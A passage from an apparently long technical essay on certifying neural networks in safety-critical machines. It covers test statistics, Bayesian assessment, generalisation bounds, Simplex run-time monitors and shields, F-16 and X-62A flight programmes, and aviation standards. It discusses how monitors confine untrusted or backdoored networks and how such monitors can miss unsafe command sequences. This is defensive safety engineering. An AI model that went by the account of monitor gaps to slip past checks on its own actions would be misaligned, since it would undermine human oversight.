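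Simulation can make up some of the difference. Three billion hours at ten commands a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs, which a small network on graphics processors could probably process in weeks. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The assurance then depends on how far we can trust the simulator and the program that judges whether each output was right.

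### Prior evidence

These calculations leave out what engineers already know about the component. A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that an assessor with no prior knowledge, after seeing t₀ hours without a failure, should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. Such an assessor would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free tests to give the component even a 50 percent chance of surviving the next billion hours.

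A strong prior belief would shorten the tests, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify one. If a development method had succeeded in all n earlier projects, the probability that it succeeds again would be (n + 1)/(n + 2), or only 11/12 after ten projects. They thought proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case.

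*Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses this difficulty. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the least favourable full prior distribution consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They assessed the claim that a car causes at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile, the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. The assessor assigns a prior probability θ to the car meeting a goal g a hundred times stricter than p.

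In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only just worse than p, which makes the two hardest to tell apart. After n miles without a fatality, confidence in the claim is then

θ exp(−gn) / (θ exp(−gn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn))

The car needs 69 million miles to reach 95 percent confidence if θ is 0.9, and 476 million if θ is 0.1. A classical calculation, which uses no prior beliefs, gives 275 million. No number of miles supports a claim stricter than g, because the assessor has no evidence for anything better.

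One failure can cancel the reduction in required miles. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ and θ = 0.9, the formula gives a requirement of about 186 million fatality-free miles. With a single fatality, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles.

The method is most practical for modest targets. If testers are already 90 percent confident before testing that a vehicle fails at most once per 10,000 miles, they need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to show that it fails at most once per 1,000 miles. The classical method needs about 3,000. Such a target could suit a slow farm vehicle in a closed field.

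Much depends on where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues expect much of it to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, 2020) would also base it on formal verification of the network and on how its developers built and trained it. This combines proofs with tests in an orderly way. But a figure such as 0.9 should be based on how often similar components turned out to be safe, and few verified networks have been in service long enough to provide that evidence.

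A retrained network needs further testing even if it is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the developer then retrains its network. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the car needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the old version met the goal but has only the comparison with it as grounds for trusting the new one.

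The trials must also be independent, but successive moments of driving are not. If one success makes the next more likely, a long run of successes may be due more to that dependence than to a low failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant impact. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that an assessor with too little prior confidence should not bother with operational tests, because even favourable results eventually lower confidence.

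Poor records can also make a cautious assessor too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it makes two needless interventions and misses two dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor has to make assumptions about their type, and assumptions that look cautious can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a detailed log, when the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

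### Do the tests resemble use?

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to the mix of conditions in those tests. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in clear weather and half of them in freezing fog. If 1 image in 10,000 shows fog, the overall miss rate is 0.015 percent. In a region where 1 image in 100 shows fog, the same detector misses 0.51 percent, 34 times as many. The developers could easily overlook this, because 3,000 random images from the first region have a 74 percent chance of including no fog.

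Developers therefore also choose difficult scenarios to test. This finds failures faster, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that even complete coverage of a list of scenarios leaves the probability of a crash in service unknown. The search may also turn up faults that hardly matter. In some large software systems, a third or more of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those may improve safety less than fixing a single fault that causes one every five years. Scenario tests can yield a failure rate if the testers know how often each scenario occurs, but they can only guess the frequency of the rarest ones.

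Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator wants applicants to supply bounds on the gap between a network's true error rate and its error rate on examples. Two textbook versions of these *generalisation bounds* show what they can deliver. If n test examples played no part in training, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. To reduce ε to one in a million, the developer would need about 1.8 trillion examples.

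The bound is much weaker if the developer uses the training examples themselves. The training program picked the network because it did well on those examples, so the bound has to hold for every network that the program could have picked. With W weights of b bits each there are 2 to the power Wb possible networks, which gives

ε = √((Wb ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

ε is 0.19 for a network with 13,000 8-bit weights, about the size of one ACAS Xu network, trained on a million examples. Such a network could make no mistakes on its training examples and still be wrong on 19 percent of inputs. With a million weights, ε is above 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate, although researchers have found tighter bounds.

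The European regulator, EASA, managed a two-year research project on such problems, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). For the project, Airbus Protect, the French metrology institute LNE and the company Numalis studied guarantees of generalisation together with robustness and the representativeness of data. These topics belong together because a generalisation bound gives little assurance if the data do not represent the operational design domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants would typically support a theoretical bound with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. Because the bounds are large, the tests would probably provide most of the assurance.

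### Attacks that find nothing

In the Orange Book's penetration tests, a team that knew the design looked for weaknesses instead of imitating normal use. Adversarial testers look for weaknesses in a network, usually with the kind of counterexample search that some verifiers run before attempting a proof. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to either kind of test, because the testers choose their trials rather than sampling them at random.

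A successful attack proves that there is a flaw, but how much a failed attack shows depends on how good the attackers are. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a component has a serious flaw, and a team of attackers finds such flaws 80 percent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50 to 17 percent. If the team finds such flaws only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44 percent.

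Evaluators of operating systems could only guess at a testing team's success rate, while evaluators of neural networks can estimate it by planting errors in other networks and counting how many the team's attack finds. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The errors planted in SoundnessBench's networks escape the usual quick searches, and someone who plants a backdoor could hide it just as well.

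If the network and the region of inputs are small enough, adversarial testers can use a verifier to prove that the region contains no successful attack, which the tiger teams could not do. But repairs make more work for them than for the tiger teams. A vendor could patch a flaw in an operating system and leave most of the code alone, whereas retraining on successful attacks can change every weight. The attacks that failed against the old network are then no evidence about the new one, so the testers have to repeat them.

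*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) traces test-based certification back to the Orange Book and proposes gathering separate evidence on a network's training data, training process and behaviour. Its example is a network that detects malicious software. The training data passed because a check found no samples that an attacker might have planted, but the training process failed because it included neither of two techniques that make networks harder to fool. The network also failed on behaviour, missing every adversarial sample when the standard required it to catch more than 95 percent. A certificate based only on the training data would therefore have been misleading.

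### What documents can establish

Records can show where the training data came from, who labelled it, which dataset and settings produced the weights, and what requirements the developers set. Collins Aerospace submitted such records to the US Federal Aviation Administration for its cruising-altitude network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they covered the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The agency agreed that such evidence could meet its requirements for this function, which only advises the pilot.

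A test score means little unless the records show that no test image was also a training image, that the tested weights are the ones in service, and that the developers did not keep retraining until they got a good score on the same test set. Such retraining would let the test images influence the choice of network. Data records also help an evaluator notice gaps, such as a shortage of images taken in fog.

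A record of the training cannot replace the design description that even class C1 required, or provide a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, still could not agree on what reliability to claim for a system built with its recommended practices. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not inspire confidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should do about expensive analyses that predict extremely rare accidents and so often turn out to be wrong.

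Documenting a network should at least take less work than documenting a system did under the Orange Book, because training software can automatically log the data version, settings and results of every run. Developers also need those logs to find out why a new version of the network performs worse than the last.

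## Can a proved monitor make up for an unproved network?

Engineers can often keep a machine safe without proving anything about its neural network, if they prove that a small monitor that overrides dangerous commands works correctly. For this to work, ordinary sensors must measure everything the monitor has to check, which they don't in many camera-based systems. A safe action must also still be available when the monitor intervenes, which is not the case in some tasks.

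The Orange Book used the same idea. Evaluators did not verify the editors and mail programs on a machine, because the trusted computing base confined them even if they were malicious. The Basic Security Theorem holds whatever those programs do, so nobody has to specify them. Engineers can try to treat a neural controller as an untrusted program too.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*. Its inventors wanted to test complicated new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while a machine was running, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody trusts, a simple safe controller as a backup, and a run-time monitor. With a neural network as the untrusted controller, each control cycle goes like this:

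1. The network reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from all of those states, the network's command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes control.
5. The network gets control back once the machine is well within the safe region.

The engineers have to prove that the backup keeps the machine safe when it takes over in any state within some region, and that the monitor always switches to the backup before the machine can leave that region. A machine that starts in the region then stays there whatever the network does, by the same reasoning as in the Basic Security Theorem.

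The backup can be far simpler than the network because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the two need not do the same job. For example, a car's network may handle overtaking and lane changes while its backup can only stop the car.

Neither proof depends on the network's weights, so both still hold if the network is retrained, has rounding errors or contains a backdoor. They even cover a network that keeps learning in service, which no change plan can handle. But they cover only safety, not how well the network does its job.

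A monitor can also make statistical testing feasible. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours. To keep accidents below one in a billion hours, the monitor can then miss at most one dangerous command in a million. Testers could support these two claims with about 3,000 failure-free hours for the network and 3 million simulated emergencies for the monitor, instead of 3 billion hours for the whole system. The simulated emergencies would have to resemble the ones the network causes.

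### Shields and filters

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the network altogether, while a *shield* checks each command and replaces only the unsafe ones. A *barrier-function filter* is a shield that outputs the safe command closest to the network's.

A filter and a Simplex monitor respond differently to an unsafe command. The machine's deviation x follows x′ = 1.2x + u, and the machine becomes unsafe when the deviation exceeds 1 in either direction. At x = 0.5, any command u between −1.6 and 0.4 keeps the next deviation within the limit. If the network proposes 0.9, a filter changes it to 0.4, whereas a Simplex monitor switches to the backup's command, u = −0.5x = −0.25.

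Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter for aircraft that blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the filter has no effect. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1. The team tested the filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human pilot flew the aircraft in all of these tests, so they don't show how the filter would work with a neural network.

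### What control adds to the reference monitor

Anderson's panel set three requirements for a reference monitor, and all three apply to a monitor for a neural controller. Control needs a fourth.

| Requirement | Orange Book system | Machine with a neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with the monitor | Hardware and the kernel protect the TCB's memory | The network cannot change the monitor's code, limits or sensor readings |
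| The monitor always runs | Every access goes through the TCB | Every command to the brakes, motors or control surfaces goes through the monitor |
| The monitor is small enough to analyse | True of a small kernel, rarely of a large operating system | True of a few formulas and a simple backup, but not of a large vision network |
| A safe action is still available | Always true, because the TCB can refuse any access | True only if the monitor intervenes early enough |

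Engineers can meet the first two requirements by established means, such as a separate computer or a verified kernel like seL4. In NASA flight tests with small drones, Ancel et al. (2024) ran the safety functions independently of the unassured autopilot.

The fourth requirement has no counterpart in the Orange Book because denying access leaves a secure system secure. But a car moving at 20 metres per second keeps moving if the monitor only blocks the network's next command. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed, which may be well before the machine reaches the limit.

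Suppose the motor in the one-variable example can deliver only commands between −0.1 and 0.1. At a deviation of 0.8 the machine is still within its limit of 1, but even with the strongest correction the deviation grows to 0.86, 0.93 and then 1.02, so no controller can keep the machine within its limit. The strongest correction can stop the deviation from growing only up to 0.5, so the monitor must keep the deviation within 0.5.

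Such a region is often hard to calculate in advance for an aircraft. Singletary and colleagues therefore simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight, starting from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated aircraft returns to normal flight without breaking a limit.

### A braking example

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and there is a delay of up to 0.1 seconds before they take effect. With v for the speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the car needs

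vt + v² / 2a = 20 × 0.1 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres

so the monitor must act when the obstacle is 42 metres away. This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. A monitor that trusts nothing about the network must allow for the worst command the network could give. If the engine can add 3 metres per second every second, the required distance rises to 43.2 metres.

The monitor needs only the speed, the distance and this formula. If a wheel sensor and a radar measure the speed and distance, the guarantee depends only on those sensors, the brakes and the road surface, however bad the network is.

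Now suppose the distance comes from an unverified vision network that may be wrong by up to 10 metres. If the monitor waits until the network reports 42 metres, the obstacle may really be 32 metres away, and the car will then hit it at 10 metres per second. The engineers can instead set the monitor to act at a reported 52 metres. The car then starts to brake at a true distance between 42 and 62 metres, which is safe but may be 20 metres earlier than necessary.

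However, the new setting works only if the vision network's error never exceeds 10 metres. This is a claim about the network's output for every image the camera might take, and the monitor was supposed to make such claims unnecessary. If the network fails to detect the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to check and never acts. In the Orange Book's terms, the vision network has become part of the TCB because enforcement of the safety rule depends on it.

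### Monitors on fighter aircraft

The monitor with the best service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, supervises human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. Hard manoeuvres can make a pilot lose consciousness, and Popular Science describes two such cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which the system saved the pilot.

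Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

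This record shows that a monitor can make up for a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human, though it is not a proof. Conditions are favourable because the ground does not move, so the system can rely on a stored map, and pulling up usually works if done early enough.

The best-known test of the same idea with neural networks used the X-62A aircraft. The Test Pilot School and the US defence research agency DARPA flew AI agents on it from December 2022 to September 2023, according to Defense One (2024). The programme ended with mock dogfights against a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to disengage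 the AI during the dogfights.

Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly, the test results alone would be very weak evidence, supporting only an upper limit of about one failure in seven flights. The safety case depended on a system of "safety trips" that engineers had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits and, when the aircraft approaches one, disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

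The trips also let the team update agents quickly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. There was no proof about the agent's weights, so the team had none to redo after a revision.

AI agents have since taken on harder tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 they steered the X-62A through 27 intercepts of other aircraft using an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights by an AI agent on an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising. These programmes still rely on a person as the final safeguard, so they show how to test unproved networks safely more than how to certify a machine that must operate on its own.

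### Limits that a monitor can miss

A monitor can work exactly as designed and still let dangerous commands through if the design leaves something out. In July 2023 the Air Force used neural networks, trained by trial and error in simulation, to fly the XQ-58A, a large unmanned aircraft. The aircraft's own computer clipped each command to a permitted range and disconnected the network if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The network could also disconnect itself, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time.

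*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a hazard analysis that assumed the network might do anything at any moment. The analysis showed that the command limits checked each command separately, so they could not stop an unsafe combination of two permitted commands. The limits also ignored earlier commands, so a network could swing the aircraft in growing oscillations using only commands that passed the check.

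The analysis also found that testers could not easily adjust the speed and altitude bounds, so they could not test the automatic disconnect without flying the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot's display showed when autonomy mode was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode. Bowers and Thomas call the overall arrangement "effective but imperfect".

A formal proof that the limiter clips every command correctly would not have revealed any of these problems. McLean made a similar point with System Z, where the theorem held but the definition of security was too weak. Rules for a monitor are usually much easier to write than a full specification of the network, but somebody still has to check that they rule out every dangerous behaviour.

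### Standards and official reports

Aviation already has a standard for this approach, known there as *run-time assurance*. ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021) sets out a practice for using it to keep aircraft systems with complex functions within safe bounds. A NASA report by Brat and Pai gives the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separate recommendations on the monitor, the backup, and how they fit into the rest of the aircraft. Treating these separately makes sense because even a perfect monitor doesn't help if the backup fails.

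The FAA still treats this question as open. In June 2026 it published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, based on work done between September 2021 and September 2024. The project assessed run-time assurance along with other techniques. It recommended new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research into real-time monitoring and how people interact with AI.

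### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument

The most developed argument for relying on monitors is Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from the traditional rule that high assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they argue that developers should trust these components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems, which they call guards. Some guards should be conventional software with high assurance.

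One of their examples is a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area. The guard needs only the drone's position, the boundary and how quickly the drone can turn back, so conventional engineering is enough. They also cite nuclear power, where simpler and better-assured shutdown systems back up the more complicated ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby's premise about understanding is too strong for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, because verifiers can determine whether these networks satisfy given properties even though nobody understands the individual weights. But a guard against collisions would also have to predict the aircraft's motion, which such proofs don't cover. For larger networks, the premise is hard to dispute at present.

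Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that their approach has the most trouble with perception. Any system that interacts with the world needs an accurate model of it. In a self-driving car, a learned perception system builds this model, and they hold that nobody can assure its accuracy. A guard that uses the same model will make the same mistakes.

The guard can use a different sensor or a second network, but different networks often fail in the same conditions. Suppose each of two networks misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000. If the second network misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the first one misses, perhaps because low sun blinds both cameras, both miss 1 in 10,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared faults are common in learned components and recommends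 combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor. It applies the Simplex design to perception, backing up the network with a simpler, verifiable method of detecting obstacles.

A radar or lidar that detects "something solid ahead" is therefore more useful to a guard than a second pedestrian detector, although the guard may still miss a low kerb or brake for a plastic bag.

### Interventions that come too often

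A monitor can be safe but intervene so often that the network is useless. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead is ordinary in traffic. A monitor that treats the car ahead as a stationary obstacle requires a gap of 42 metres, so it would brake almost constantly.

The engineers can allow a smaller gap because the car in front is also moving. If it travels at the same speed and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 42 − 25 = 17 metres is enough. If it brakes no harder than the car behind, 2 metres is enough. Each reduction relies on a stronger assumption about the car in front, and both assumptions fail if that car hits a parked lorry and stops at once.

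The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same trade-off. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, since a fighter pilot may need to fly very low on purpose. Singletary and colleagues developed their blended filter because traditional safety trips are often too restrictive for high-performance flying.

More onboard computing can also let the monitor intervene less often, but it makes the monitor a larger program that takes more work to prove. Zheng and colleagues describe switching rules based on real-time reachability, which means calculating the machine's possible future states from its present one instead of relying on a fixed safe region for all conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes adapting the safe regions to the current context and choosing among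 several candidate controllers.

### Switching back and forth

If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the machine is barely safe, the network may immediately cause another intervention. Switching between controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. Suppose two numbers (x, y) describe the machine's state. Under controller A the next state is (2y, 0), and under controller B it is (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings any state to (0, 0) within two steps. If they alternate, starting with B, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, growing without limit.

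A proof that the machine never leaves its safe region still holds if control switches repeatedly between the network and the backup, provided the monitor checks every step. A proof that the backup brings the machine to rest may no longer hold, because it assumes that the backup stays in control. The usual fix is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time, or until the machine is well away from the limit.

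The transfer itself can also be a problem, and *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) warns about its speed and smoothness. Gray said that after a safety trip on the X-62A, things still seem to be getting worse at first and then slowly improve. An experienced test pilot can wait for the improvement, but a surprised passenger might grab the controls.

### Tasks with no safe fallback

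An aircraft in the air cannot stop as a car usually can, and even a standard emergency manoeuvre may be unsafe in some states. Bowers and Thomas give the example of an unmanned aircraft that breaks off its landing because it wrongly estimates that the crosswind is too strong. Going around for another attempt is normally the cautious choice, but it is dangerous when the aircraft is almost out of fuel. A monitor with a fixed backup of "climb and try again" would need to check the fuel level and have an alternative.

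Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a task where both perception and the fallback are difficult: keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Their study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, describes a hypothetical system in which cameras on the nose and both wings supply images, neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading, and the autopilot steers. It covers one version that a pilot can override and another that nobody can, which might be needed, for example, if the pilots were incapacitated.

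Comparing the cameras may reveal that one has failed, but it may miss errors that fog or worn runway markings cause in all the networks. If the monitor detects a problem, something must still steer the aircraft as it rolls at high speed. A satellite or radio guidance system could provide a backup if it is accurate enough. Without one, the backup would have to recognise the runway from camera images, and a proof would again have to include a vision network.

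## How do safety regulators and standards grade learned components now?

Aviation regulators have so far been willing to accept learned components only at the lower levels of their schemes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed on a way to approve one small network that advises pilots. Its European counterpart, EASA, announced in March 2024 that it would not initially accept learned components at the two most critical levels. Industrial and automotive standards are less explicit about where a network may be used. None of these schemes requires a proof about a network.

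### Attained and required assurance

An Orange Book class or a Common Criteria EAL records the assurance a product has attained, whereas a safety level in aviation or industry records the assurance it needs, based on how much harm its failure could do. If a software failure could make an aircraft crash, the software is level A before anyone has written a line of it. Software may therefore be called level A even though its developers may not have produced the evidence required for that level.

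The Orange Book left the question of need to a companion guide, *Computer Security Requirements*, which the Department of Defense issued in June 1985 and which people called the Yellow Book. It gives the most sensitive data on a system and the least-cleared user a number each, and subtracts:

risk index = rating of the data − rating of the user

Unclassified data rates 0, Secret data 3 and Top Secret data 5. An uncleared user rates 0 and a user with Secret clearance 3. The index determines the lowest acceptable class. The requirement is stricter in an "open" environment, where someone without sufficient clearance could have planted malicious code in the applications, or where change control is weak.

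| Risk index | Lowest class, open environment | Lowest class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | Beyond current technology | A1 |
| 6 or 7 | Beyond current technology | Beyond current technology |

(At index 0, there is no minimum class if every user may see everything on the machine.)

The Air Force's Pentagon data centre had Secret-cleared programmers and Top Secret data, so its index was 5 − 3 = 2 and it needed a B2 system. Uncleared users on a machine with Top Secret data gave an index of 5, and in an open environment even an A1 system was not enough. In such cases the guide recommended adding other safeguards, such as clearing more of the users.

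Safety standards first use risk to set the level a system needs, as the Yellow Book did, and then list the evidence for each level. As with the Yellow Book, the required level can be clear when nobody knows what evidence would meet it. This is roughly the case for neural networks at aviation's highest assurance levels.

### Levels A to E in aviation

DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, is the main standard for aircraft software. It sets the software's level by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, and someone other than the developer must check some of them.

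| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Independently checked | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and each condition's own effect (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Statements |
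| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A, aviation's highest level, differs from level B mainly in requiring more thorough tests and more independent checks. The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. They must still run some tests on the real hardware. Formal methods are optional at every level, so level A has no counterpart to the formal specification and proof that the Orange Book requires at class A1.

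A proof about a network would not be enough to satisfy DO-178C, because the standard also requires developers to trace code to requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examine how far a frozen network could meet the existing rules. DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code directly. They propose training the network before software development starts, then treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. This is reasonable because a network is a list of simple arithmetic operations that a programmer can code directly.

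Levels A, B and C require developers to trace low-level requirements to high-level ones, which nobody can do for a list of weights. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network could meet every level D objective without any new rules.

Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as a data file that the software reads. DO-178C allows this, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file. They consider that impossible for large networks. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, a verifier might be able to check much of that behaviour, if somebody first wrote properties for the whole input range.

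A network can therefore pass at level D because the standard sets few requirements for how level D software works internally. The obstacle begins at level C, well below the levels at which a failure is likely to kill anyone.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces the objectives that a network cannot meet with others designed for training, and calls the result *learning assurance*. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data it has not seen, and be robust.

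Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right side goes up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for learning in a joint project that ended in 2020. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps of the resulting W:

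1. Engineers set the requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect and label data, and divide it into sets for training, for choosing between candidate networks, and for the final test.
3. They choose the kinds of network to try, the measures of success, and the computers and software for training.
4. They train networks and select the best one.
5. They evaluate the selected network on the test data to see how well it copes with new inputs and where it fails.
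6. They convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check that the converted network still has the required properties, and that it is fast enough and fits in memory.
8. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that everyone used it correctly.
9. They verify the requirements for the system as a whole.

The first and last steps use conventional methods. Training is at the bottom of the first V and conversion at the bottom of the second. The second V matters because rounding and quantisation can change a network's behaviour after training. EASA covers this in its objectives by asking developers to assess every conversion and any difference between the computers used for training and for verification.

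The concept paper adjusts its objectives to the assurance level. Developers must satisfy some objectives with independent checks and others without, and can decide whether to satisfy the rest. EASA also expects strictly separate training and test sets for the more critical components, but might allow some overlap for less critical ones. Suppose a detector is right about every image it was trained on and wrong about 5 percent of new images. If a tenth of the test images are also training images, its measured error is 4.5 percent. The difference would hardly matter for an advisory tool, but the developer has to know how large the overlap is.

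The concept paper also has a second scale, which ranks how much authority the AI has. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it may act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority to decide and act. This scale is largely separate from the assurance level. For example, a system that only advises a pilot can still be safety-critical if bad advice could cause a crash.

Proof can help developers meet some objectives, such as verifying that the trained network is stable over its whole operational design domain. A verifier can prove this for a controller with a few measured inputs, but not for a camera network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal analysis of networks as one way to comply, so proof is one kind of evidence among several in the European scheme, as it is in DO-333.

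EASA also expects some developers to be unable to meet every objective because they cannot examine the network's inner workings closely enough. They must add a safeguard, such as a run-time monitor with a conventional backup. The safeguard may make up for gaps in learning assurance or in explanations of the network's output, but not for a missing safety assessment. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, as saying that calling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

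### The limit at levels A and B

According to its concept paper, EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items (single pieces of hardware or software) at level A or B. EASA's stated reasons are that operators have little experience with the new guidance and that nobody has yet established how to meet several of the harder objectives at the highest levels. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

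The limit is stricter for ground-based air traffic systems. These use two other scales, and the concept paper excludes levels 1 and 2 of one and levels 1 to 3 of the other. Its table of objectives puts the least strict excluded level on each scale in the same column as aircraft level C, which EASA accepts.

EASA is also stricter about unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels. It would accept this only at level D and its equivalents, citing the lack of mature generalisation bounds for such networks.

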